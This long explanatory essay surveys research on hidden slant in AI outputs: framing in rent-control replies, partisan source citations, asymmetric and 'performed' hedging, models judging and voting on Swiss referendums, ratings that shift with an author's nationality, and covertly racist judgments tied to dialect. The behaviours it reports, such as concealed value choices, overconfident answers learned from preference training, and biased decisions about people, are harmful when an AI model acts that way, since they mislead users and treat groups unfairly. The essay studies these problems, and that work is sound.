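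The two $2.9 billion figures are separate estimates, one of a gain and the other of a loss, that happen to match. In the Cato Institute brief, the economists assign 58 percent of the loss to people who already lived in San Francisco and 42 percent to people who came later. On those figures, existing residents had a net gain of about $1.2 billion, and later arrivals lost about the same amount. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each group's interests should count, a contestable judgment that housing data can't settle. Neither reply mentions the rent that landlords lost, so someone comparing the two would notice their disagreement about tenants but not this shared omission.

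Models can write opposing accounts of a subject on request. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had small models write articles under the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", once as a socialist journalist and once as a capitalist one. One article warned of the risks to ordinary people, and the other treated the turmoil as an opportunity for investors. People who checked a sample of the articles identified the intended leaning only 75 percent of the time, even though the models had been told to take a side. The slant in the rent-control replies would probably be harder to spot, because it isn't in the vocabulary.

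### Does this happen when nobody asks for a slant?

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, tested summaries of 20,344 news articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They asked four models for three summaries of each article: one that suited Democrats, one that suited Republicans and one that was neutral. They then measured how easily a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set. Their index is a subtraction:

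> P = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

Here "diff" is how well the classifier told the two sets apart. A negative P means the neutral summaries were harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones, and so presumably more like them. P was negative for every topic and model. The average ranged from −2.05 percent on LGBTQ+ rights to −3.63 percent on guns, where the largest single figure was −9.49 percent.

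These differences are modest, and the models date from 2023. The index also depends on how each model writes partisan summaries. If a model writes a crude caricature of a Republican summary, even a fair neutral summary will look more Democratic by comparison. Some of the slant is also easy to see. In an example that Vijay and colleagues print, a supposedly neutral summary of an article about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico urged stricter gun laws. The study is better evidence that a request for neutrality can fail than that calm prose conceals a slant. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which also tested older models, reports that most of them changed the framing of the original without being asked, for example from neutral to negative, in about 15 percent of their summaries. One small model did so in 34.5 percent.

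*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) covers a less visible problem, the choice of definitions. It uses the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a word has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. For example, a manager might give a model a stack of CVs and ask who is most "qualified", which could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. The model may name a candidate without mentioning that the answer depends on the definition, and the manager may take this for an objective assessment. The paper calls it "normative smuggling" when a model's criteria replace the user's and the result looks neutral. A chatbot that assumes a housing policy "works" if it increases the supply of housing does the same to a user who cares about evictions.

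Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, but they think models differ in three ways. A single model can apply the same reading to a vast number of requests. Users may be more inclined to treat its polished reply as final than they would a friend's opinion. And there is usually no equivalent of a court's published reasoning, named judges and right of appeal. The point about users is a conjecture, and the paper classifies risks without measuring how often they occur. It cites an experiment in which several models applied the same written principles to a set of scenarios and disagreed in 85 percent of them about what counts as humanity's benefit. A person who consulted only one of the models would have seen no sign of the disagreement. Agreement between the models would not have solved the problem, because they might all have made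 the same contestable choice.

The clearest evidence concerns sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit published in September 2026 by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard collected 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots and checked them for citations of twelve websites that resemble local newspapers but have ties to political groups, six on the left and six on the right. It found at least one such citation in 48.2 percent of the answers, with rates from 29.2 percent for Grok to 70.8 percent for ChatGPT. Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan.

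The chatbots usually named the site, but the names don't show the partisan connection. In Alaska's Senate race, American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. A voter would reasonably assume from either name that the site was a local paper. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text itself.

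NewsGuard benefits commercially when people worry about chatbots' sources, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It also built the questions around the twelve sites, so the rates may be higher than voters would encounter in ordinary use. The audit did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

Journalists have independently found similar problems, though. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was picking up such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *Washington Post* tests of how often chatbots cited a website that one man had built with AI to influence their election answers. ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its election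 answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, and that both cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at broadly similar rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a test of four chatbots by the evaluation company Forum AI. Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error, so more than half failed for other reasons.

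### All writing selects

Nobody can write a hundred words about rent control without leaving things out. Selection becomes a fault when it is both undisclosed and systematically tilted towards one side. Reporting lopsided evidence as lopsided doesn't count as favouring a side. A tenants' union can hand out the first rent-control reply as a leaflet, because readers who see the union's name know what kind of selection to expect. A chatbot that switched between the two replies at random would be unreliable but not partial. A chatbot that consistently gives one of them to people who think they are getting a neutral overview is at fault.

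Detecting what a model habitually omits requires separate tests, and even a clear pattern may not come from partisan bias. In the NewsGuard audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent, but the progressive networks had also published far more during the period. A chatbot that draws on whatever is most plentiful could be impartial between the parties in Gert's sense, because it would favour the right if the right published more. Its answers would still favour whichever side published most, and readers would not know who had paid for the articles.

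An AI answer only needs to include those of the eight choices that would change its conclusion if someone made them differently. For rent control, a one-sentence disclosure could be that San Francisco's law helped people who already had apartments at the expense of landlords and people who arrived later, so whether it "worked" depends on how much each group should count. A reader who cares mostly about newcomers can then reach a different verdict from the same facts.

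Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. Sometimes the user has already made that choice. A tenant who asks whether a rent cap would help her stay in her flat has said which outcome matters to her. She needs to know about the covered tenants who stayed, and the landlords who found ways to remove others, more than she needs the citywide supply figures.

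## What does hedging tell the reader, and what can it conceal?

Both rent-control replies in the previous section end with the same hedge, that the effects "may differ in other cities". This is fair, because the figures come from one city. But the choice that most shaped each reply was which outcome to judge the policy by, and neither reply hedges it. A hedge weakens a stated claim, and a writer who picks one outcome and ignores another doesn't state a claim about that choice, so there is none to hedge.

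### Four jobs a hedge can do

People use much the same words for quite different purposes:

| What the hedge does | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports uncertainty about a fact | "The law probably raised rents across the city." | Look at the evidence on rents |
| Reports disagreement among people | "Economists disagree about rent freezes." | Ask economists |
| Softens a claim out of politeness | "You might want to look at that figure again." | Nothing to check, since the speaker may be certain that the figure is wrong |
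| Protects the speaker | "This may not apply in your circumstances." | Nothing to check, unless the speaker says which circumstances |

A hedge can serve several purposes at once, and its wording alone often doesn't show which. *Writing without conviction*, an analysis of 26 molecular biology articles, describes scientists' hedges as expressing precision and caution but also deference to colleagues who might object. A model trained partly on such articles may reproduce the deference along with the precision, even though it has no colleagues to defer to.

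A hedge that reports disagreement can mislead a reader who needs to know what the evidence shows. For example, "Some economists doubt that a rent freeze would make affordable housing more available" is true, but "some" makes the doubters sound like a small group, when they were a large majority of the economists who gave an opinion in the Kent Clark Center's poll.

### Calibration, and where it stops applying

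A speaker is *calibrated* when the claims they make at each level of confidence turn out to be true about as often as that level implies. Suppose "probably" means a 70 percent chance, and a model attaches it to 100 claims. If about 70 are true, the model is calibrated. If 95 are true, it is underconfident, and if 50 are, it is overconfident. A single false claim does not show that the model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model should get about 30 of the 100 wrong.

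Readers take a word like "probably" to mean a range of confidence levels. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages read AI answers with hedges of varying strength and gave the lowest and highest confidence that each wording seemed to express. Their ranges averaged 22 percentage points in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as less confident. Only seven to ten readers per language gave usable responses, so these differences are tentative, but a fair test of calibration has to allow each word a range.

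Models also lose information when they put their uncertainty into words. Terranova and colleagues compared several signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The probability that the model assigned internally to each option was the best calibrated, followed by how often its repeated answers agreed, then its hedges, and last the percentages it stated. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines an extreme case in which a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70 percent internal confidence and gets exactly 35 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user never sees it because the model words every reply as "The answer is X".

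A model can also be well calibrated overall and still favour one side. Suppose it assesses disputes over deposits and marks 50 claims by landlords and 50 by tenants as "probably" true. If 45 of the landlords' claims and 25 of the tenants' prove true, the total is 70 out of 100, which looks right for "probably". Yet the model has understated how likely the landlords' claims were to be true and overstated the likelihood of the tenants'. Checking whether hedges favour a side therefore requires measuring calibration for each side separately.

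Calibration doesn't apply to a pure dispute about values. "Rent control is probably unjust" may express real doubt, but nobody can count how often such claims prove true, because the two sides have no agreed way to judge them. Calibration still applies to factual claims within the dispute, such as how much rents rose, and to claims about what people think, such as "most tenants support the law".

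### Does AI text perform hesitancy?

Some hedges make a text sound humble without specifying what is uncertain. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to count these hedges in a study of "epistemic-rhetorical miscalibration", a mismatch between how strongly or elaborately a text makes its claims and how well it supports them. The corpus has 225 argumentative texts, 75 each from experts, non-experts and AI models. The experts' texts came from outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and the non-experts' from Medium and *Real Life* magazine, all published before ChatGPT's release. Four models wrote the rest on questions taken from the experts' topics, with instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty".

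Bakhshi distinguishes two kinds of marker. "Genuine" markers, such as "may", "probably", "we measured" and "judging by the biopsy results", tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of confidence. "Performed" markers include stock phrases about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers", and vague qualifiers, such as "from a certain perspective" when the writer never names the perspective. A language model can code the text sentence by sentence, and the density is the number of markers divided by the number of sentences.

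| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers for each performed one | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The performed markers were about twice as dense in the models' texts as in either human group's. Models also left the question open at the end of 24 percent of their essays, compared with 2.7 percent for experts.

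The bottom row of the table simply divides the averages above it. Bakhshi's own ratio adds one to the performed density before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. The densities are so small that the added one is much larger than the performed density, so the ratio mostly reflects the genuine markers. It places the models (0.217) above the non-experts (0.172), whereas simple division places the models last. A second score, which combines rhetorical devices with both kinds of marker, is nearly twice as high for models as for experts (0.017 against 0.009). But the performed density is one of the factors in that score, so it doesn't independently confirm the doubling.

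The categories are too crude to show that models fake their doubts. They sort phrases by form, but phrases with the same form can be informative or empty. Bakhshi's example of a performed marker is "It depends on how one defines causation", but "it depends on what you mean by 'works'" is useful in a chatbot's answer about rent control if the next sentence lists the meanings. A coder who judges one sentence at a time could miss that. "May" counts as genuine even if the writer has no evidence, and so does "clearly", which expresses confidence rather than doubt.

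The comparison has other weaknesses. Bakhshi used a language model as the coder and did not establish its reliability against human coders. Only the models received the instruction to engage with uncertainty. Bakhshi suspects that this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it might equally have prompted the models to display some. The study does support the finding that models given these instructions used phrases of the performed kind about twice as often per sentence as people did. Judging whether those phrases were empty would require reading them in context.

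### When one side gets more of the caveats

Even if every hedge in a text is accurate, the text can favour one side by hedging the other side's claims more. In the deposit dispute, a model might write, "The landlord paid for professional cleaning. The tenant claims that she may already have had the flat cleaned." It could as easily write that the tenant had the flat cleaned and the landlord claims to have paid for more. If neither has a receipt, the first version is unfair to the tenant and the second is unfair to the landlord.

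*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms of this *asymmetric hedging*. One is a differential hedge rate, in which a text qualifies inconvenient facts but states convenient ones flatly. Another is asymmetric scepticism, which means requiring more proof from one side than from the other. The order of clauses also matters. A sentence about a speech that was well received but included controversial claims leaves a better impression if it ends with the good reception.

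Dismissal is a more extreme form. Suppose a reply spends 60 words on each side of a proposal, but 30 of the words on the opposing side state an objection and then rebut it. The space is equal, yet the reply endorses 60 words of argument for the proposal and only 30 against. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, call this kind of difference *assertion asymmetry* and measured it in eight models' answers on 28 debate topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. On social questions, all eight models disproportionately dismissed arguments for authority over personal freedom. When an answer opened with such an argument, the model raised it only to reject it 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent when the opening argument was libertarian. On economic questions the difference was smaller, and in two models it went the other way.

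Unequal hedging can be fair. An accurate answer about whether the climate is changing should put more caveats on the sceptics' case, because the evidence for it is weaker. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that they measured emphasis, not whether the arguments were sound. So a gap in hedging is a reason to suspect partiality only if the two cases are about equally strong, or if the model would have hedged an equally weak case from the other side less.

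Heavily hedging every answer would remove the asymmetry between left and right and make a model look balanced, but its users would learn very little. Phan and colleagues scored how similarly models treat matched subjects from the left and right, and separately how helpful the answers are. When they added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its score for similar treatment rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

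### The hedging gap in sixteen languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) measured asymmetric hedging on a larger scale. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten in response to a neutral request, about 74,000 in all.

They first tested whether "neutral" passages always fall at the same point between the two sides. For each combination, they trained a classifier to distinguish passages in favour from passages against, then used it to place the neutral ones between the two. Only 12 percent of the total variation in position was systematic. The rest came from differences between individual passages, mostly because of how the prompts were worded. The language of the request accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation, and the choice of model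 for 12 percent. On democracy, for example, neutral passages requested in Arabic fell closest to the case in favour, and those requested in Japanese fell closest to the case against. No language leaned the same way on every topic. The effect of language might also partly reflect the particular translations, since there was only one set.

For hedging, a model grader (Gemini 3 Flash) rated the passages from 1, a direct argument with no caveats, to 5, so many caveats that the position is hard to find. The rubric came from Anthropic's paired-prompt test. The measure is a subtraction:

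> hedging gap = average rating of passages against − average rating of passages in favour

The gap averaged +0.43 steps on the scale. It was positive for every model, from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse, and in every language, from 0.18 to 0.71. English and German had the largest gaps, roughly 1.6 times the average, and Swahili and Japanese had some of the smallest. Testing only in English would therefore have overstated the typical gap.

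The consistency is impressive, but it doesn't show a political slant. "In favour" meant in favour of whatever phrase the prompt contained, and some of the phrases are strange things to oppose. One possible prompt asks for a news article about healthcare access that focuses on cost and opposes "medical services". Others oppose "school systems" or "democratic governance". A careful human writer would add caveats to those articles too. The 14 topics also include real controversies, such as gender policies and migration, but an average over all of them can't separate hedging on one side of a live dispute from hedging on a position few people hold. Prompts for and against a rent freeze would be a better test, because each side has serious defenders.

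Another weakness is that the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, also wrote some of the passages, and it found the smallest gap in its own. Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether its even-handedness grades favoured its own passages, but they did not do the same for the hedging scores and had no human ratings to compare those scores with.

### When "nuance" is a cover

A model can also hedge a whole question by calling it complex. Under the editorial standards that Goldfarb and colleagues drew up with experts and published in October 2026, an answer may present a question as nuanced only if its content is complex enough to justify the label. The answer also may not use nuance to hide that it is one-sided.

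Suppose a chatbot writes that rent control is "a nuanced issue" and follows that with four sentences about lost housing supply. Deleting the opening would remove an impression of balance but no information about rent control. The answer would meet the standard if it also explained that the San Francisco law helped existing tenants and hurt people who arrived later. The standards include similar removal tests, along with examples of answers that pass and fail.

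Two experts who applied the standards independently reached an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That score covers their overall verdicts on neutrality, so it doesn't show how well they agreed about nuance. Experts can also disagree about whether a question is really complex. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim theirs is the only or best definition of neutrality.

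The rule can catch an empty appeal to complexity in a single answer, but not a selective one. Phan and colleagues use the term "weaponized nuance" for calling a matter complex when the conclusion is unwelcome and simple when it is welcome. Each answer might describe real complexity, so a reader would see the pattern only by comparing that answer with the model's answers to similar questions where the evidence favored the other side.

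### What would disappear with the hedges

Training models not to hedge would be a mistake. The San Francisco study's conclusion about citywide rents would read like a direct measurement if its published abstract left out the word "likely". Phan and colleagues penalise hedging in part of their training method to stop models from evading questions, but such a penalty could also discourage hedges that express real doubt.

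DeVilling argues that ordinary training already pushes in this direction. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. According to DeVilling, people tend to choose the confident answer over the one that admits uncertainty, so models learn to assert things they have no information about, such as when a user's package will arrive. The essay draws only on other people's experiments, but *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research with similar results. One study found that models favored decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and hedged little. In another, the models' reported confidence averaged 94 percent, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

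These findings seem to contradict Bakhshi's, but both could be right. The same model might hedge too little, by giving a wrong date without a warning the reader could have used, and also hedge too much, by writing in an essay on consciousness that the question "admits no easy answers", which tells the reader nothing.

### When a hedge informs and when it hides a judgment

A hedge is informative when the reader can tell what is uncertain and what would settle the question. The calm reply in the deposit dispute, "The landlord's account appears somewhat better supported", includes neither. A better version would show the tenant what to look for: "Only the landlord has provided a receipt. A bank statement showing that the tenant paid a cleaner would change this assessment." But even this hedge about her evidence can't show whether the model held the landlord to the same standard.

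A hedge hides a value judgment when it makes the judgment look like uncertainty about the evidence. Even if the San Francisco estimates were exactly right, someone would still have to decide whose interests count for more. "Rent control may not be worth its costs" hides that choice because it sounds as if another study could settle the matter. A chatbot could instead write that the law was worth its costs only if keeping existing residents in their homes matters more than the losses to newcomers and landlords. That sentence doesn't need a "may", and readers who disagree with the weighting can see where to object.

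## Do models that answer neutrally also decide neutrally?

A chatbot can answer a hard question with "it depends", but a model that has to grade an essay, choose between two replies, vote on a law or rule on an appeal must deliver a result, however much it hedges. Developers often use models to score the outputs of other models, partly because the models' own answers look balanced enough to make them seem like fair judges. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested whether models that give balanced answers are also balanced when they judge.

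They took about 900 questions that divide people from ten datasets. The questions range from matters of taste (is live music more enjoyable than recorded music?) and manners (is it rude to bite your nails in public?) to unsolved problems (are there parallel universes?) and politics. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, dealt with the questions in four ways:

- Answering: the model says that it agrees, disagrees or finds the question debatable. "Debatable" counts as neutral.
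- Scoring separately: the model reads a short case for each side, one at a time, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. Equal scores count as neutral.
- Comparing: the model reads both cases together and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- Judging a debate: two copies of a model argue opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy picks a winner or declares a tie.

The table gives the percentage of neutral results, as a simple average over the ten datasets.

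| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Comparing | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | under 1 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | under 1 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 13 | 38 |
| All five | 70 | 39 | 6 | 33 |

Every model answered most questions neutrally but was rarely neutral when it compared two opposing cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku called 92 percent of the unsolved problems debatable but never declared a tie between the cases for and against. Debates ended in ties more often than direct comparisons, though the debate judges also had different instructions. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that current training may produce only "a facade of neutrality".

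### Does picking a winner mean taking a side?

A judge can score one argument above another without favouring its position, just as a teacher can give an essay for school uniforms a B+ and an essay against them a B. The judges in the Meta study were asked to consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth of each case, and the transcripts show that they gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position. When they scored the cases separately, the winner's lead averaged only about 1.1 points out of 10, but the study counted any lead as a departure from neutrality.

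The answers were also neutral so often in large part because "debatable" was a listed option. When Radharapu and colleagues removed that option, the average share of neutral answers GPT-4o gave on nine of the datasets fell from 71 to 38 percent. On questions where the evidence on the web conflicts, it fell from 85 to 31 percent. GPT-4o's separate scores for the same nine datasets were equal 32 percent of the time, so removing the neutral option closes most of the gap between its answers and those scores. The 38 percent is less certain because GPT-4o itself judged which of the free answers were neutral. The options can't explain the direct comparisons, where GPT-4o could always choose a tie but did so only about one time in nine.

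Radharapu and colleagues tried to isolate the judges' own preferences by replacing the written cases with a bare "yes" and "no". On the more political and personal questions, GPT-4o gave nearly all of these answers the lowest marks, with unhelpfulness as the stated reason, so most of its scores were equal. These equal scores aren't evidence of neutrality, because the answers contained no arguments to grade. The researchers also varied the debating models and found that each judge declared about the same share of ties regardless of which models debated. They infer that a model's stance is probably inherent. But the share of ties doesn't show which side won the other debates, so a judge could call a third of all debates a tie and still favor the better debater in all the others.

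The judges' reasons are better evidence of a preference. In moral dilemmas, they often favoured saving more lives. On whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens, they relied on constitutional precedent. Both judgments are contestable, and a user who saw only the same model's answer of "debatable" would not have known about them. An experimenter could test how much such preferences matter by giving each side the stronger essay in turn and checking whether the model picks the stronger essay or keeps picking the same side.

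A tie is sometimes the wrong result, because a judge who declares one when the evidence strongly favors one side creates false balance. One of the questions is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about which questions belong in such a collection.

### From a questionnaire to a ballot paper

The models in the Meta study looked neutral until they had to judge. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) starts with answers that visibly lean to one side and examines whether that lean persists in a vote.

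In the first half of the study, 66 models filled in Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler compared their replies with those of 184 members of the National Council, a chamber of parliament. As in earlier research on other questionnaires, the models leaned left. For each of eight leading models, he also correlated how far right each party was with how much the model agreed with it. The average correlation was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from left to right.

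In the second half, nine leading models were given official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 percent of them, which left eight models to analyse. This time the average correlation was +0.34, although no individual model's was statistically significant, and most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more on the ballots.

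How far left a model stood on the questionnaire did not predict how far left it voted (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weak evidence, because a study of only eight models could easily miss a real connection. The change within each model is more convincing. The correlation moved in the same direction for all eight, which gave the lowest p-value possible in Barmettler's test with that many models (0.008).

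Barmettler prefers the explanation that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but are less willing to support a proposal that has drawbacks. But the questionnaire was not very abstract. It asked, for example, whether Switzerland should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and it gave the models arguments for and against, while the referendum summaries left such arguments out. The two tests also covered different proposals, and one had four possible answers while the other had two.

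Memorized results are another possible explanation, since most of the referendums took place before the models' release. The votes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss majority on 97.9 percent of them. Barmettler argues that memorized results wouldn't determine which party a model's votes match. But they could if the centrist parties are usually on the winning side, as one might expect of parties near the middle in a majority vote. He found no significant drop in the models' agreement with the public on referendums held after their release, but for two of the models the comparison included only eight such votes each.

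Two models voted yes on few of the 48 proposals. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, voted yes on 3, and Mistral Large, from France, voted yes on 8.

| Share of "no" votes | Proposals where "yes" was progressive | Proposals where "yes" was conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% |

The differences between the columns are small enough to be due to chance. By Gert's standard, a model that rejects nearly every proposal may be impartial between left and right, as the coin-tossing grader was among students. It still makes a contestable judgment about how strong the case for changing a law must be, and that judgment benefits people who are content with the present law, whichever party they vote for. A citizen who asked Grok about a single proposal could not tell that it would probably have rejected the opposite proposal too.

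Even this aversion to change depended on the details of the request. When Grok saw the full booklet, with arguments from both sides, its yes votes rose from 6 to 25 percent, though it also refused more often. Mistral Large voted yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, though the Romansh figure is less reliable because the model refused 42 percent of those ballots. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also varied by language, voting yes 54 percent of the time in French and 94 percent in Italian. But GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9 percent of the referendums.

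*Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports similar instability in law. When the researchers asked models how an ordinary person would understand a legal text, changing the format of the question could lead a model to a completely different conclusion. So a list of options, a default of "no" or a change of language can make a model's decisions differ from its answers, even without any hidden preference for one side.

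### The same text from a different author

The ballot summaries had no named author, but most essays, complaints and job applications have one. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how naming a supposed author affects a model's judgment of a text. They had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no information about the author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model.

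When no author was named, the ratings averaged more than 90 percent for every combination of writer and rater. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the published study, presents this as good news. But all four models could share a bias, and the same models had written the statements, so high ratings are unsurprising.

When the supposed author was "a person from China", all four models agreed less. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest average fall, 6.18 percent. On international relations its agreement fell by 24.43 percent, compared with 14.22 percent for Grok 2 and 2.64 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The fall for Mistral's model, 4.51 percent, wasn't statistically significant.

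Some ratings fell to zero when the statement's author was given a nationality. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when "a person" had written it and at zero when the person was from China. Its explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person could be expected to accept the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95 percent, but at zero when the author was American, because the proposal didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale picked out these examples, and the averages show that most ratings changed far less.

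Germani and Spitale think the models treat people as likely to share their government's position and mark down statements that don't fit. They doubt that the models are hostile to Chinese people. The American example supports their explanation, and so does the war in Gaza, on which DeepSeek agreed slightly more with supposedly Chinese authors. If they are right, the models were partly rating how likely such a person was to make the statement instead of how good the statement was. This would most hurt dissidents, whose views differ from their government's by definition.

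The ratings are partial by Gert's standard, whatever the motive, because they change with the author's nationality while the text stays the same. A single rating would not reveal this, because DeepSeek gave a relevant-sounding reason each time. Its 85 percent rating of the Taiwan statement came with a minor reservation that the text overlooked the complexities of the One-China policy. The same consideration was grounds for a zero when the text was attributed to the other author.

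A model can rate text lower when it is labelled as AI-written and still favour the way AI writes. Three of the four models rated statements attributed to an AI slightly lower, by less than 1 percent. But Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that models choosing between products or academic papers preferred the ones with AI-written descriptions more often than people did.

The University of Zurich recommends asking a model to evaluate a text twice, once with the source named and once without. This helps when the source label can be deleted, but not when the writing itself suggests the author's background.

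### When the cue is in the writing

The best-known evidence on such cues comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they gave the models tweets in African American English and standard American English, some matched in meaning and others unmatched.

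When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the models' strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", but their strongest associations with speakers of African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". The researchers then ran hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For defendants convicted of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent for speakers of standard English.

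OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, but not its predecessor GPT-3, on people's ratings of its replies. This training made the model's statements about African Americans much more favourable but left its associations with African American English about as negative as before. Measuring only the models' stated opinions would therefore have made the training look successful.

These results are dated, since the newest of the twelve models was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the others were small models that nobody would have used to make decisions about people. Real courts also don't decide cases on a single tweet, and much of the method relies on the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which can differ from what it would write after considering a full case.

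In a second line of research, Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), a model reads a list of words and writes one of two names or groups beside each. The score is a sum:

> bias = share of one set of words that follows the stereotype + share of the opposite set that does − 1

Suppose a model puts a typically Black name beside 8 of 10 negative words and a typically white name beside 7 of 10 positive ones. Its score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every word followed the stereotype. Models that showed little bias when asked outright scored well above zero. Bai and colleagues also asked models to make small decisions, such as which of two people in a drawing competition should draw the subject with unpleasant connotations. Either choice is harmless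 on its own, and only a tally of many choices can show a pattern.

Newer studies have found that the associations persist:

- *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. None showed bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.
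- *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical topics, found an average score of 0.38. Larger models did worse: GPT-4o scored 0.45 and a very small Qwen model 0.22.
- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the dialect method to ten models with downloadable weights and to three housing situations: choosing a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English.

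Abdullah and Orji's most interesting result concerns Nigerian Standard English, the variety that educated Nigerians use in formal settings. The models favoured tenants who used it over those who used standard American English, but penalised it in closer relationships, such as with a roommate. If the models were reacting only to nationality or race, they should have treated it like Nigerian Pidgin, so prestige seems to matter as well. But a model produced the Nigerian versions of the sentences, and only two native speakers checked them, so some of the differences may reflect how a model imitates Nigerian writing.

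*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran Bai and colleagues' word test with models that reason before they answer, and found that reasoning reduces some of the biases but not all. The most capable models of late 2026 all reason this way, so scores from older models may overstate the bias of these newer ones.

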